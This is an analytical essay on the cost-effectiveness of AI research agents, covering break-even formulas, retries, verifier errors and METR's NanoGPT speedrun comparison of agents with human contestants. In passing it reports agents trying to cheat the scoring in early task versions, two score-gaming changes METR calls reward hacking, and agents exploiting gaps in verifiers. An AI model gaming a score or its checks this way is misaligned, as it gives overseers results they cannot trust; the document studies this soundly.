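Combining this with the cost-of-pass gives the longest task on which the agent is worth using. Let a be the agent's cost per hour of task length and b the human's hourly cost. One attempt costs a · t and a success takes 2^(t/h) attempts, so the agent costs a · t · 2^(t/h) per solution. The human costs b · t. Setting the two equal and cancelling t gives 2^(t/h) = b / a, so the break-even length is:

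t* = h · log₂(b / a)

An agent a hundred times cheaper than a human breaks even on tasks 6.6 half-lives long, and another tenfold price cut adds only 3.3 half-lives. For an agent with a two-hour half-life, that cut raises the break-even length from 13 hours to 20. Doubling the half-life at the old price would raise it to 27 hours, which a price cut alone could match only by making the agent 10,000 times cheaper than the human. The 13-hour figure also assumes that checking the agent's attempts costs nothing, although at that length the agent fails on average 99 times for each success.

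*On Economics of A(S)I Agents* (Stakenborg, 2026) uses dollar costs to estimate these limits. In its base case, an agent with a five-hour horizon takes 80 steps per hour of human work at $0.22 a step, or $17.60 an hour, and the human costs $150 an hour. The formula then gives a limit of 15.5 hours. In the paper's table, the agent costs 3.3 times as much as the human on a 24-hour task and 30 times as much on a 40-hour one. Frontier agents now have longer horizons, which raises every limit in proportion.

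### If failure becomes less likely later in a task

Ord no longer thinks that the risk is constant. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted evidence for a more flexible curve:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. The fitted κ was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans. An earlier paper also suggests a κ below 1. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are 4 to 6 times shorter than those they complete half the time. A constant risk of failure would make them 3.1 times shorter, and a κ of 0.7 would make them 5 times shorter.

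The break-even length becomes h · [log₂(b / a)]^(1/κ), which makes price cuts much more valuable. With a κ of 0.7 and a hundredfold cost advantage, the break-even length is 15 times the horizon, and another tenfold price cut raises it to 27 times. Checking cancels much of this gain. The table applies both curves to Stakenborg's base case, with a review that takes a fifth as long as the task.

| What the buyer pays for | Limit with constant risk | Limit with declining risk (κ = 0.7) |
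|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 15.5 hours | 25 hours |
| Tokens and review | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| Review only, if tokens were free | 12 hours | 17 hours |

But a declining curve doesn't show that the risk declines within a task. Suppose half the 20-hour tasks suit the agent and half don't. The agent will succeed on more 20-hour tasks than its record on short tasks suggests, even if its risk on any one task never changes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves usually fitted to these data are compatible with a constant or even rising risk within each task.

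Repeated runs of the same task give more information. In METR's published runs, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a declining risk. For five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising risk. In the newer release, the result depended on whether task lengths came from timing people or from METR's estimates. These findings rest on assumptions that Zhao says cannot be verified from the data, so it is too early to rely on either column of the table for very long tasks.

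*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) provides a more direct test by lengthening the same kind of task, using generated tasks and 10,664 agent runs. Steady geometric decay, as in Ord's original model, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. In the others, the success rate stayed high until a critical length and then fell sharply. When there is such a sharp drop, retries are unnecessary for tasks below the critical length and nearly useless for longer ones.

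### Checkpoints and partial progress

The half-life calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the whole attempt and that the agent must start over. Engineers can often avoid a full restart by dividing the task and testing each part.

If an agent has a two-hour half-life and costs $1.50 an hour, it completes a 20-hour task once in 1,024 attempts, at an average cost of $30,720. A human who costs $150 an hour does the same task for $3,000. If the task is divided into ten two-hour parts, with an automatic test after each, the agent needs an average of two attempts per part and finishes the task for an average of $60. If the human instead spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, the total is $810.

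Stakenborg objects that dividing a plan between several agents makes failure more likely if the risk is highest at the start, because each new agent has to go through that early period. This is true when every agent in the chain must succeed the first time, but not when someone can test and repeat each part separately, as in the example.

A better objection is that research often can't be divided this way. An error in an experiment's design may show up only in the final result, after every intermediate test has passed. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes but still seemed to struggle in settings without clear feedback. An engineer would also find checkpoints hardest to write in those settings.

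Partial progress changes the fallback calculation too. Suppose a failed attempt leaves behind useful code that saves the professional a share s of the work. The expected cost becomes:

M + R + (1 − p) · (1 − s) · H

In the research example, an agent with a 5% success rate wasn't worth trying. If a failed attempt saves the expert 10% of the work, the expected cost falls from $1,260 to $1,146 and the agent becomes worth trying. A failure can also cost more than it saves, for instance if the expert adopts the agent's mistaken explanation and spends a day on it.

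### Why later attempts are worth less

If every attempt has the same independent chance p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and thirty give 96%. Real agents do worse because their failures are correlated. The same model tends to misunderstand the same task in the same way. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who found that in METR's data 83% of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. One of Zhao's illustrative curves has a shape close to the typical estimate for frontier models in the newer data. On tasks of the length that an agent with this curve completes half the time, a second attempt at each raises the share solved at least once from 50% to only 57%, because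 some of the tasks are much harder for the agent than others. If they were all equally hard, the share would rise to 75%.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 attempts at each of 300 software bugs. The share of bugs it fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. This gain is large, but smaller than it would have been if the model had been equally likely to fix every bug. In that case, 15 attempts would have been enough to fix 93% of them.

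An attempt cost $0.0072, so the marginal cost of a fix is easy to estimate:

| Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Cost of each additional fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | $0.05 |
| 5 | 29.6% | $0.21 |
| 250 | 56% | $6.69 |

These costs assume that the agent uses all its attempts on every bug. They would be lower if it stopped at its first success. Five attempts also fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost. This is partly why Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argued that agent evaluations must control for cost. Otherwise developers can reach the top of a leaderboard just by building a more expensive agent.

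A buyer should therefore stop at some point even when each attempt is cheap. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, and the buyer can't tell which are which. The average is 10%, as before. With $20 attempts, free checking and a $1,200 expert, another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1.7%. After eleven failures, the task is probably one the agent can't do, and the next attempt's chance of success has dropped to 1.6%, so the buyer should call the expert.

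Research agents often work on tasks with continuous scores, where more attempts raise the best score instead of the chance of a pass. METR staff report in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the best score on RE-Bench kept rising as they added attempts, although they had expected it to level off quickly. A single long run typically plateaued, but restarting helped. Choosing the best attempt was easy because agents could usually see their scores as they worked.

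The improvement still slows down. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds less than the one before. A commenter on the METR staff's post likewise expects returns to best-of-k to be logarithmic at best. Returns are better when a few attempts produce exceptionally large gains. But if agents can reach only some of the possible improvements, as in the apple-picking model, no number of attempts will find the rest.

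### Wrong answers that pass the check

More attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones. Proof checkers do this almost perfectly, and the bug-fixing experiment used each project's own tests to do it. Brown and colleagues also tried mathematics problems on which answers were chosen by majority vote or by a second model that scored them. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which these methods chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Erol and colleagues found that the extra answers needed for majority voting with three or four votes cost more than the improvement was worth on all six of their datasets.

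When correct attempts are rare, many of the attempts that even a fairly good verifier accepts are wrong. Suppose that 10% of attempts are correct, and that the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so 69% of accepted attempts are correct. If 1% of attempts were correct, the figure would be 17%. To reach 95% at the original success rate, the verifier could accept no more than about 0.6% of wrong attempts.

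Retrying makes this worse if tasks differ in difficulty. The earlier agent has a 20% chance of success per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. If it tries each task until the verifier accepts an answer, 83% of the accepted answers to the possible tasks are right. On the impossible tasks, the verifier accepts a wrong answer after an average of 20 attempts and $400. Overall, 42% of accepted answers are right, compared with 69% if the agent tries each task once. A laboratory that gives its agents a larger budget can therefore get more accepted results, but with a smaller share of them right.

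Accepting wrong solutions can cost more than the attempts themselves. Suppose each wrong solution wastes a week of a researcher's time, worth $6,000. If 31% of accepted solutions are wrong, the errors add about $1,900 to the cost of each accepted solution, which is more than the $1,200 it would have cost to have the researcher in the example do the task.

Few research verifiers are as good as a proof checker. Software tests often miss what matters to the people who maintain the code. Another METR post, "Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main", reports that maintainers would reject many changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests. Human judgment is noisy too. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed with each other 71% of the time. Their automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which makes it almost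 as good as another expert but still a poor filter for rare successes.

A second check helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. Running the same test suite twice won't catch an answer that exploits a gap in the tests. An agent that can see the verifier may also find such gaps on purpose, which raises the false-accept rate above the rate an engineer measured on accidental errors.

### Picking the luckiest score

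Measurement noise causes a similar problem when results are continuous. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to a training program. Their true effects on speed average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.2%, while each timing has random error with a standard deviation of 0.4%. The change with the best measured score will appear to save about 1.1%, but on average its true saving is only 0.2%, and the rest is timing error. With perfect measurement, the agent would have found a change worth 0.5%.

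In general, with normally distributed effects and errors, the expected true gain is the measured gain multiplied by:

variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of noise)

In the example, the real saving is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16), or one fifth, of the apparent saving. Testing more changes increases the real saving and the part due to luck in the same proportion, so the real share stays at one fifth.

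Timing every change 16 times would cut the noise to 0.1% and raise the expected true gain to 0.45%, but it would take 16 times the experiment compute. Timing everything once and then re-timing only the best few usually takes less. The final estimate must come from the fresh runs alone, because choosing the winner by its original timing biases that timing in its favor. METR found that some of its agents' claimed gains on NanoGPT disappeared when they were re-validated this way.

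Noise in the scores gives agents a misleading advantage in an equal-cost comparison. An agent that makes 100 attempts has far more chances at a lucky score than a researcher who submits one carefully chosen change. If the evaluator doesn't re-validate both results, some of the agent's apparent lead will come only from having made more attempts.

### Which research tasks suit many attempts

Repeated attempts are worth the money when each attempt, including its experiments, is cheap and a reliable check costs much less than doing the work. It also helps if the attempts differ. The table gives rough judgments for some common research tasks.

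| Task | Cost of an attempt | How to check it | Many attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up processor code | Low | Correctness tests and repeated timing | Yes |
| Proving a formally stated theorem | Low | Proof checker | Yes |
| Tuning prompts or a small model's settings | Low to moderate | Benchmark score, then fresh runs | Yes, if re-validation is affordable |
| Changing how a large model is pretrained | High | A large training run | Only a few, after small-scale tests |
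| Explaining an unexpected result | Low | Expert judgment and new experiments | Only a few |
| Choosing a research direction | Low | Years of later work | No |

METR staff similarly suggest that large token budgets suit software projects that divide into parts and machine-learning experiments where trying many cheap options helps, but they say they don't yet know where the limits are. For the tasks in the bottom half of the table, an agent can propose an idea for a few dollars, but finding out whether it is good takes expensive compute or a researcher's time.

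A laboratory can move some tasks up the table by building a better verifier. If engineers spend $5,000 on a test suite that replaces a $100 expert review of each attempt, the suite pays for itself after 50 attempts, provided it doesn't accept many more wrong answers than the expert did. With an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the laboratory would recover the $5,000 after only about five solved tasks.

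## Controlled experiment: agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR published expenditure horizons for six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR ran an experiment only for the agents. It used two years of public records and interviews with two contestants to estimate what people would have achieved for the same money.

### The speedrun

Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, falls to 3.28. The hardware and the target stay the same, but contestants can change the model's architecture, the optimizer (the method that updates its weights) and the code that runs on the processors. Anyone who beats the best time submits their code, which becomes the starting point for the next attempt.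 Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

Much of the early progress came from catching up with published research. In a note from April 2026, METR used Claude Code to help classify the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas made it another 3 times faster, and ideas invented in the speedrun another 1.6 times. Record 12 cut training time by 30%, mostly by switching to a newly released software library. Only one of the first 20 records came from an original idea, the Muon optimizer, compared with a third of the records since January 2025.

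AI agents share the credit with human contributors for four of those 77 records. All four agents were built specifically for machine-learning research. One of them, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for months. But nobody outside the teams knows how much these agents spent, how often they failed or how closely people directed them, so their records are little help in comparing costs.

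METR chose the speedrun partly because results are quick and cheap to check. A training run takes less than two minutes, whereas finding out whether a change improves a frontier model can take millions of dollars of compute. Progress had also been fairly regular, so METR could estimate what an extra hour of human work achieves. Some of that progress has been useful outside the contest. For example, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted the Muon optimizer.

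These advantages also make the speedrun unrepresentative. Much AI research has no single score to optimize, and METR acknowledges that choosing a problem with a clear score and cheap tests could make agents look more useful than they are. Techniques that help a model this small may not help one a thousand times larger.

### What a 1% speedup costs a person

The two contestants METR interviewed had contributed to 25 of the 82 records. They estimated the time they had spent on six of those records, which METR chose to cover different types of optimization. The costs below assume METR's wage of $150 an hour.

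| Record | Time saved | Hours | Cost of each 1% | What took most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | $5,400 | Exploring failed ideas |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | $8,000 | Tuning a method from a paper |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | $600 | Tuning a one-line change |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | $3,000 | Reading and experiments |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | $1,800 | Reworking an old idea |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | $1,400 | Trying about 30 ideas |
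| All six | 9.8% | 142 | $2,200 | |

The cost of a 1% speedup varied about 14-fold, so an average of six records could easily be wrong by a wide margin.

To cover the rest, METR gave a language model, Opus 4.6, the code changes, discussion and timing logs for each record and asked how long one experienced engineer would have needed to develop the change from scratch. METR warned in the prompt that a five-line patch might represent weeks of work, but the estimates were still low. For record 46, the model estimated about 7 hours, while the contestant remembered 40. Across the six records, the contestants' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. This raised the average from 10 hours to about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

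The interviews alone give an estimate of 14 hours. The two methods roughly agree, which is unsurprising because METR used the interviews to correct the model. The correction is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost of a 1% speedup between $1,600 and $3,900.

With the correction, all 82 records took about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000. The first $50,000 paid for the rapid early progress, when contestants were importing known techniques and each 1% cut in training time cost only about $200. From record 19 onwards, they cut the training time by another 57%, and no single record saved more than 8%. A 57% cut equals 84 successive cuts of 1%, so the remaining $200,000 comes to about $2,400 per 1% cut.

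METR was surprised that this cost stayed so stable while training became twice as fast. It describes the pattern with a standard economic model of research, in which A is efficiency, R is research effort and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of A = R · A^(−β)

If the same effort still produces the same percentage gain after A has doubled, then 2^β is about 1 and β is about zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. But the agents in the study gained less than 2%, so the comparison only requires the human cost of a given percentage gain to stay constant over the next 2%.

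The stability may partly reflect how METR counted the hours. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months. If people were trying and failing during those first six months, their work is missing from the human cost, because METR assigned hours only to successful records. METR considers a large group of uncounted contestants less likely because the top 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the speedup. However, it concedes that leaving out any such group understates the cost of human progress.

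METR's estimate also leaves out the 500 hours that one contestant spent on background thinking. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the roughly 20 hours that METR's method assigns to an average record. If every contestant spent that much extra time, a 1% speedup would cost nearly $6,000.

The human line is also smoother than any one person's progress. An average record since early 2025 saved about 1.3% and cost about $3,100 in labour, so someone with a budget of $1,000 would usually set no record. METR's line shows a 0.4% saving at that budget only because a few such people would get lucky. METR's figures are also for a laboratory that already employs someone who knows the code. A newcomer would have to learn it first and would do worse.

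### How METR ran the agents

The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. METR ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including inference and experiment compute.

Every agent had four machines with eight H100 processors each, and tools for running experiments on them in parallel. It could measure its solutions any number of times. METR advised agents to explore ideas with a few training runs and to confirm promising ones with eight runs. The harness kept prompting them to continue until they reached a large token limit.

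Agents tried to cheat in early versions of the task, so METR locked the timer and scoring code. The locked code checks that the model is untrained when the clock starts. It also computes the loss, so the agent's code can't report a false one.

Even honest timings are hard to compare. In one recent submission, the previous record's code took 86.74 seconds on the contestant's machine, 0.7% longer than its official time of 86.10 seconds. The new code took 86.22 seconds on the same machine. That was slower than the official record, but the maintainer credited the 0.52 seconds it saved there. METR likewise measured its agents against its own reproduction of record 78.

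METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, which was practical because 40 training runs of 85 seconds use only about eight processor-hours. It also retested the three best intermediate solutions for every $500 spent. Retesting would cost much more if each training run took a day.

### What the agents achieved

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but they had spent their budgets selecting timings that were fast by chance. Their final solutions were no faster than the baseline when METR retested them, so their expenditure horizons are zero. The other four models have horizons between $600 and $3,300.

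Opus 4.8 did best, with a final solution about 1.5% (1.3 seconds) faster than the baseline and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. METR describes these gains as equivalent to one or two human contributions. They would have been notable a year earlier, when the agents in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) struggled to reproduce 19 known records even with detailed hints. But they are small next to the $250,000 of human work that went into the contest.

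Retesting also reduced the gains of the better models. The savings claimed for Opus 4.8's main changes add up to about 2%, and those for GPT-5.5's to about 1.6%. The retested savings were roughly a quarter smaller for Opus 4.8 and more than a third smaller for GPT-5.5, although overlap between changes may explain some of the shortfall.

METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes he would accept. The table shows the largest.

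| Agent | Change | Claimed saving | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the training schedule and give more of it to the last stage | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
| Opus 4.8 | Let the model look back over less text in the last stage | 0.6% | Accept, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Train past the end of the schedule and stop on reaching the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Average the output layer's weights for the final check | 0.5% | Accept, good |
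| GPT-5.5 | Freeze part of the network just before the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Load training data more efficiently | 0.4% | Accept, good |

The maintainer called the data-loading change the "coolest one". GPT-5.5 had found it by examining how long each training step took, much as a human contestant might. He described the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and unlikely to help with other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them different combinations of a few settings. METR adds that, over the past year, human contestants have also found it harder to make big improvements.

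METR treats the two brittle changes as a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Both changes depend on the exact target loss, so they would be of little use to anyone wanting a well-trained model. But the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable, including freezing parts of the network late in training. A person could perhaps have turned the rejected code into something useful.

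The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but METR estimates that these account for 60% of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. METR appears to have subtracted the full claimed savings of the rejected changes from the retested totals, which assumes that all the gains that disappeared on retesting came from acceptable changes. If the losses were spread evenly, about 70% of the speedup would be acceptable for both models.

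The headline horizons do not account for the maintainer's verdict. This omission favours the agents, because the human records they are compared with had all been accepted. Counting only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain throughout its run would have the same effect as cutting the human cost of a 1% speedup from $2,500 to $1,500. Opus 4.8's horizon would then be at most $2,000 and could be far lower.

### How much depends on the human figure

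METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models using a lower and a higher human cost for a 1% gain. The brackets in the table show the agent's gain at each horizon, which is the horizon divided by the assumed cost.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.32%) | $2,300 (0.92%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.44%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

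METR doesn't explain why the $14,400 horizon is higher than the $10,000 it planned to spend on a run. At $10,000 for each 1%, a person would need $14,400 to get a 1.44% speedup, so METR seems to have taken the agent's gain at the end of its run and assumed that further spending would add nothing. If so, the true horizon could be higher, but probably not by much. If Opus 4.8 had gained another 0.2 percentage points each time its spending doubled, the horizon would rise only to about $15,700, because human gains grow much faster with spending.

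The other entries show that the agents gained little from most of their spending. GPT-5.5's gain rose only from 0.92% to 0.94% as its spending increased from $2,300 to $9,400.

METR defends its method by arguing that an error in the human cost mostly distorts the horizon, not the improvement. This holds between the two higher costs, where Opus 4.8's horizon more than quadruples but its gain at the crossing rises by only 0.12 points, but not between the two lower ones, where the gain falls by a factor of 11. METR also writes that the ranking of the models is "roughly preserved", but the table has only two models, and GPT-5.5 overtakes Opus 4.8 when the human cost is $1,000.

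A cost of $1,000 for each 1% is probably too low. The bottom of the confidence interval is $1,600, and counting failed contestants or background thinking would raise the cost. At $6,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be around $8,000. A laboratory with cheaper or better researchers should still be wary of the headline figure.

The lower estimate also limits how much the agents could have saved. If $120 is the last budget at which Opus 4.8 matched a person who needs $1,000 for each 1%, then above that budget each 1% must have cost the agent more than $1,000. It therefore spent at least $1,320 to gain 1.32%. At METR's main estimate, a person would have charged $3,300 for the same gain, so the agent saved at most about $2,000, even if the buyer had known exactly when to stop. For GPT-5.5, the limit is about $1,400.

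### The cost of experiments

METR included experiment compute in the agents' costs but not in the humans', because it considered the contestants' spending too small to matter. The contestants spent roughly $7,000 in total on 25 records, or $280 a record. Including this would add about $200 to their cost of a 1% speedup and raise Opus 4.8's horizon from $3,300 to about $3,600. The inconsistency is minor compared with the uncertainty about the contestants' hours.

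The agents' own experiments account for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its harness, which gave agents continuous access to all their processors. It expects a better harness to reduce the cost considerably, but not to change the horizons or the largest speedups much.

This is right about the horizon at METR's main estimate of human cost. A person would charge $3,750 for a 1.5% speedup, so the horizon can't rise above that unless the agent finds a larger speedup. But the harness greatly affects whether the agent is worth using. Letting Opus 4.8 spend the full $10,000 would have cost $6,250 more than paying a person, whereas getting the same result for $1,000 with a better harness would have saved $2,750.

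If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon would also depend heavily on the harness. An agent that did the same work as Opus 4.8 for a quarter of the cost would have a horizon of at least $1,300 instead of $120.

### One run for each model

METR reports six runs and six models, so each model apparently had one run. The error bands on METR's curves come from resampling the timings of the solutions an agent found, so they don't show how much the results would change if the same agent started again and tried different ideas.

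*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, suggests that results could vary a lot between runs. The company ran agents on another track of the speedrun, in which contestants minimize the number of training steps instead of training time. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model in the same harness typically differed by 54 steps, while Opus 4.8's best run had saved only 110. With that much variation, METR's result is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is better than GPT-5.5, which finished half a percentage point behind.

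It is better evidence that both have improved on GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which found nothing that survived retesting. The size of the improvement is still uncertain, because a second attempt by Opus 4.8 might have found a 3% speedup or stalled at 0.5%. A buyer deciding how much to spend would want to know how likely each outcome was.

### What was already in the code, and in the models

Record 78 already contained contributions from agents, including Station's, which should shorten the horizons, as the apple-picking model predicts.

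METR had first tried an older starting point, record 12 from November 2024, but found that the models had learned about later records in training. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from record 14. GPT-5.5 mentioned no later records during its run, but several of its changes closely resembled them. METR discarded these runs.

For record 78, METR asked the models about later records and found no sign of that knowledge in their answers. This is more reassuring for most of the models, whose training data ends before that record, than for Opus 4.8, whose data runs to May 2026. The GPT-5.5 run from record 12 shows that an agent can produce a known improvement without mentioning its source, and METR found it hard to rule out memorization in that case.

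The developers may also have trained their models on the speedrun itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they do, but Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI used a version of the task to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives two opposite accounts of how such training would affect its results. In its list of limitations, it warns that the horizon would be unrepresentatively short. In its discussion of how to choose a problem, it says that the agent would do very well at first, which would overstate what agents can achieve on new research. The second seems more plausible if the training taught the model which kinds of change work, but the first could apply if the model mostly learned changes already in record 78. METR can't settle this from one contest and would like to measure horizons on several hard problems.

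### People who use agents

METR compared agents working alone with a line based on human records. It did not test people working with agents, as many researchers would. METR says the ideal experiment would compare people with and without AI assistance but would be difficult to organize.

The human line may not represent unaided people either. METR mentions reports of AI-assisted contributions to the speedrun, and any hours contestants saved this way would make human progress look cheaper. The horizons would then understate how well agents compete with unaided people. The assisted line is more relevant to a laboratory whose researchers all use AI tools.

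Prime Intellect had already tried something closer to collaboration in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026). Agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks on the track that counts training steps. They could read other contestants' submissions, and staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or redirect its work. Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human record.

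The agents depended heavily on people's ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. After people overtook the agents' earlier results, Prime Intellect restarted the agents, which combined the new human methods, tuned them and took the lead again. One would expect this alternation between people and agents if human discoveries create work that agents can do cheaply.

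The agents used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, this would cost about $42,000, excluding tokens and staff time. Prime Intellect used processors that were otherwise idle, so its real cost was probably much lower, but a laboratory that had to rent them might not find 60 fewer training steps worth the expense.

### Newer models

METR's study does not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect tested all three in August 2026, as part of 153 runs with 18 models. The agents had no internet access and started from a baseline that needs 3,290 training steps, while the best human submission needs 2,600. The table, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, compares the newer models with the two best models from METR's study.

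| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

The best results are not directly comparable because Prime Intellect let some runs continue for much longer than others. However, the two Opus models ran for almost the same time. Opus 5 saved 370 steps with 292 experiments, and Opus 4.8 saved 272 steps with 427. Opus 5 therefore saved nearly twice as many steps per experiment, and experiments accounted for most of the spending in METR's runs.

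Prime Intellect found that almost all the models had similar ideas and that the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models often abandoned an approach after one bad result, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments three times and ran eight repeats only when it seemed worthwhile. They also went back to failed ideas after changing the rest of the code. In 42 runs, agents discovered that they could reduce noise without using more compute by comparing two versions with the same random seed.

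None of this required a new method, and Prime Intellect saw no new methods from the agents. It was unsure whether the speedrun gave the agents too little room for original work or they were incapable of it. In the apple-picking model, better testing increases the rate at which an agent finds improvements. It may also let an agent find small improvements that were previously out of reach, if earlier agents could not tell them from noise.

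After 24 hours, Opus 5 had saved 2.2 times as many steps as Opus 4.8. If it also gained 2.2 times as much on METR's task, its horizon there would be about $8,000. That assumption is generous because Prime Intellect's agents started from a tuned baseline with most of the known improvements removed, while METR's started from code that contestants had been refining for almost two years. The newer models may also have seen more of the relevant research in training.

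Prime Intellect did not estimate what people had spent to reach 2,600 steps, so its results don't give an expenditure horizon. Fable 5's best run used about 1,670 processor-hours, or $5,000 at the same assumed price. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of each model and continued only the most promising after a day, so the full cost would also include $1,000 or more for the discarded runs, plus the cost of the tokens.

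Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%, equivalent to about 19 successive cuts of 1%. METR estimates that each early 1% cut in the original contest cost $200, so at that rate a person would have matched Fable 5 for about $4,000. At the later cost of $2,500 per cut, it would have taken about $47,000. The agent was more expensive than a person at the lower rate and probably much cheaper at the higher one. The lower rate may be closer for people who can borrow known methods, as the early contestants did. However, the original contest measured training time, while Fable 5's result is measured in steps. An optimizer that needs fewer steps can take longer per step, so a 17% cut in steps may not cut training time by 17%.

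Agents looked less capable in a test that started from more mature code. According to Prime Intellect, the AI company Intology gave agents about 2.7 days on a single eight-processor machine in its NanoGPT-Bench test, and they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

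## Benchmarks that record what agents spend

METR could estimate what people would have achieved on the NanoGPT speedrun because contestants had left two years of records. Benchmarks of machine-learning research rarely have comparable records. They limit the agent's time or tokens, and some publish its costs, but the human result used for comparison is usually a finished piece of work with a score and no record of what it cost to produce.

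### Human scores without a human bill

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 conference papers from scratch. Unusually, people attempted the same task. According to joelbkr, the best of three attempts by people with machine-learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but the people had about four times as long.

The gap in money was probably wider than the gap in time. In a table of other benchmarks, *ResearchGym* lists 12 hours and about $466 for PaperBench, presumably for one run. A human attempt four times as long would cost $7,200 at METR's wage of $150 an hour, enough for 15 agent runs. The three human attempts together would pay for 46. joelbkr thinks the extra time was a reasonable choice in 2025, when the strongest models stopped improving after a few hours, but expects models from April 2026 to make much better use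 of a larger budget. The result is therefore mainly of historical interest.

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with human entrants in seven research competitions. It uses a scale on which the organizers' baseline solution scores 0 and the top human entry scores 100. Each agent had eight trials per task, usually of up to five hours each, and was scored on its best result. The best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model, averaged 9.3. Two thirds of that came from a single rainfall-prediction task, and the agent averaged 3.7 on the other six.

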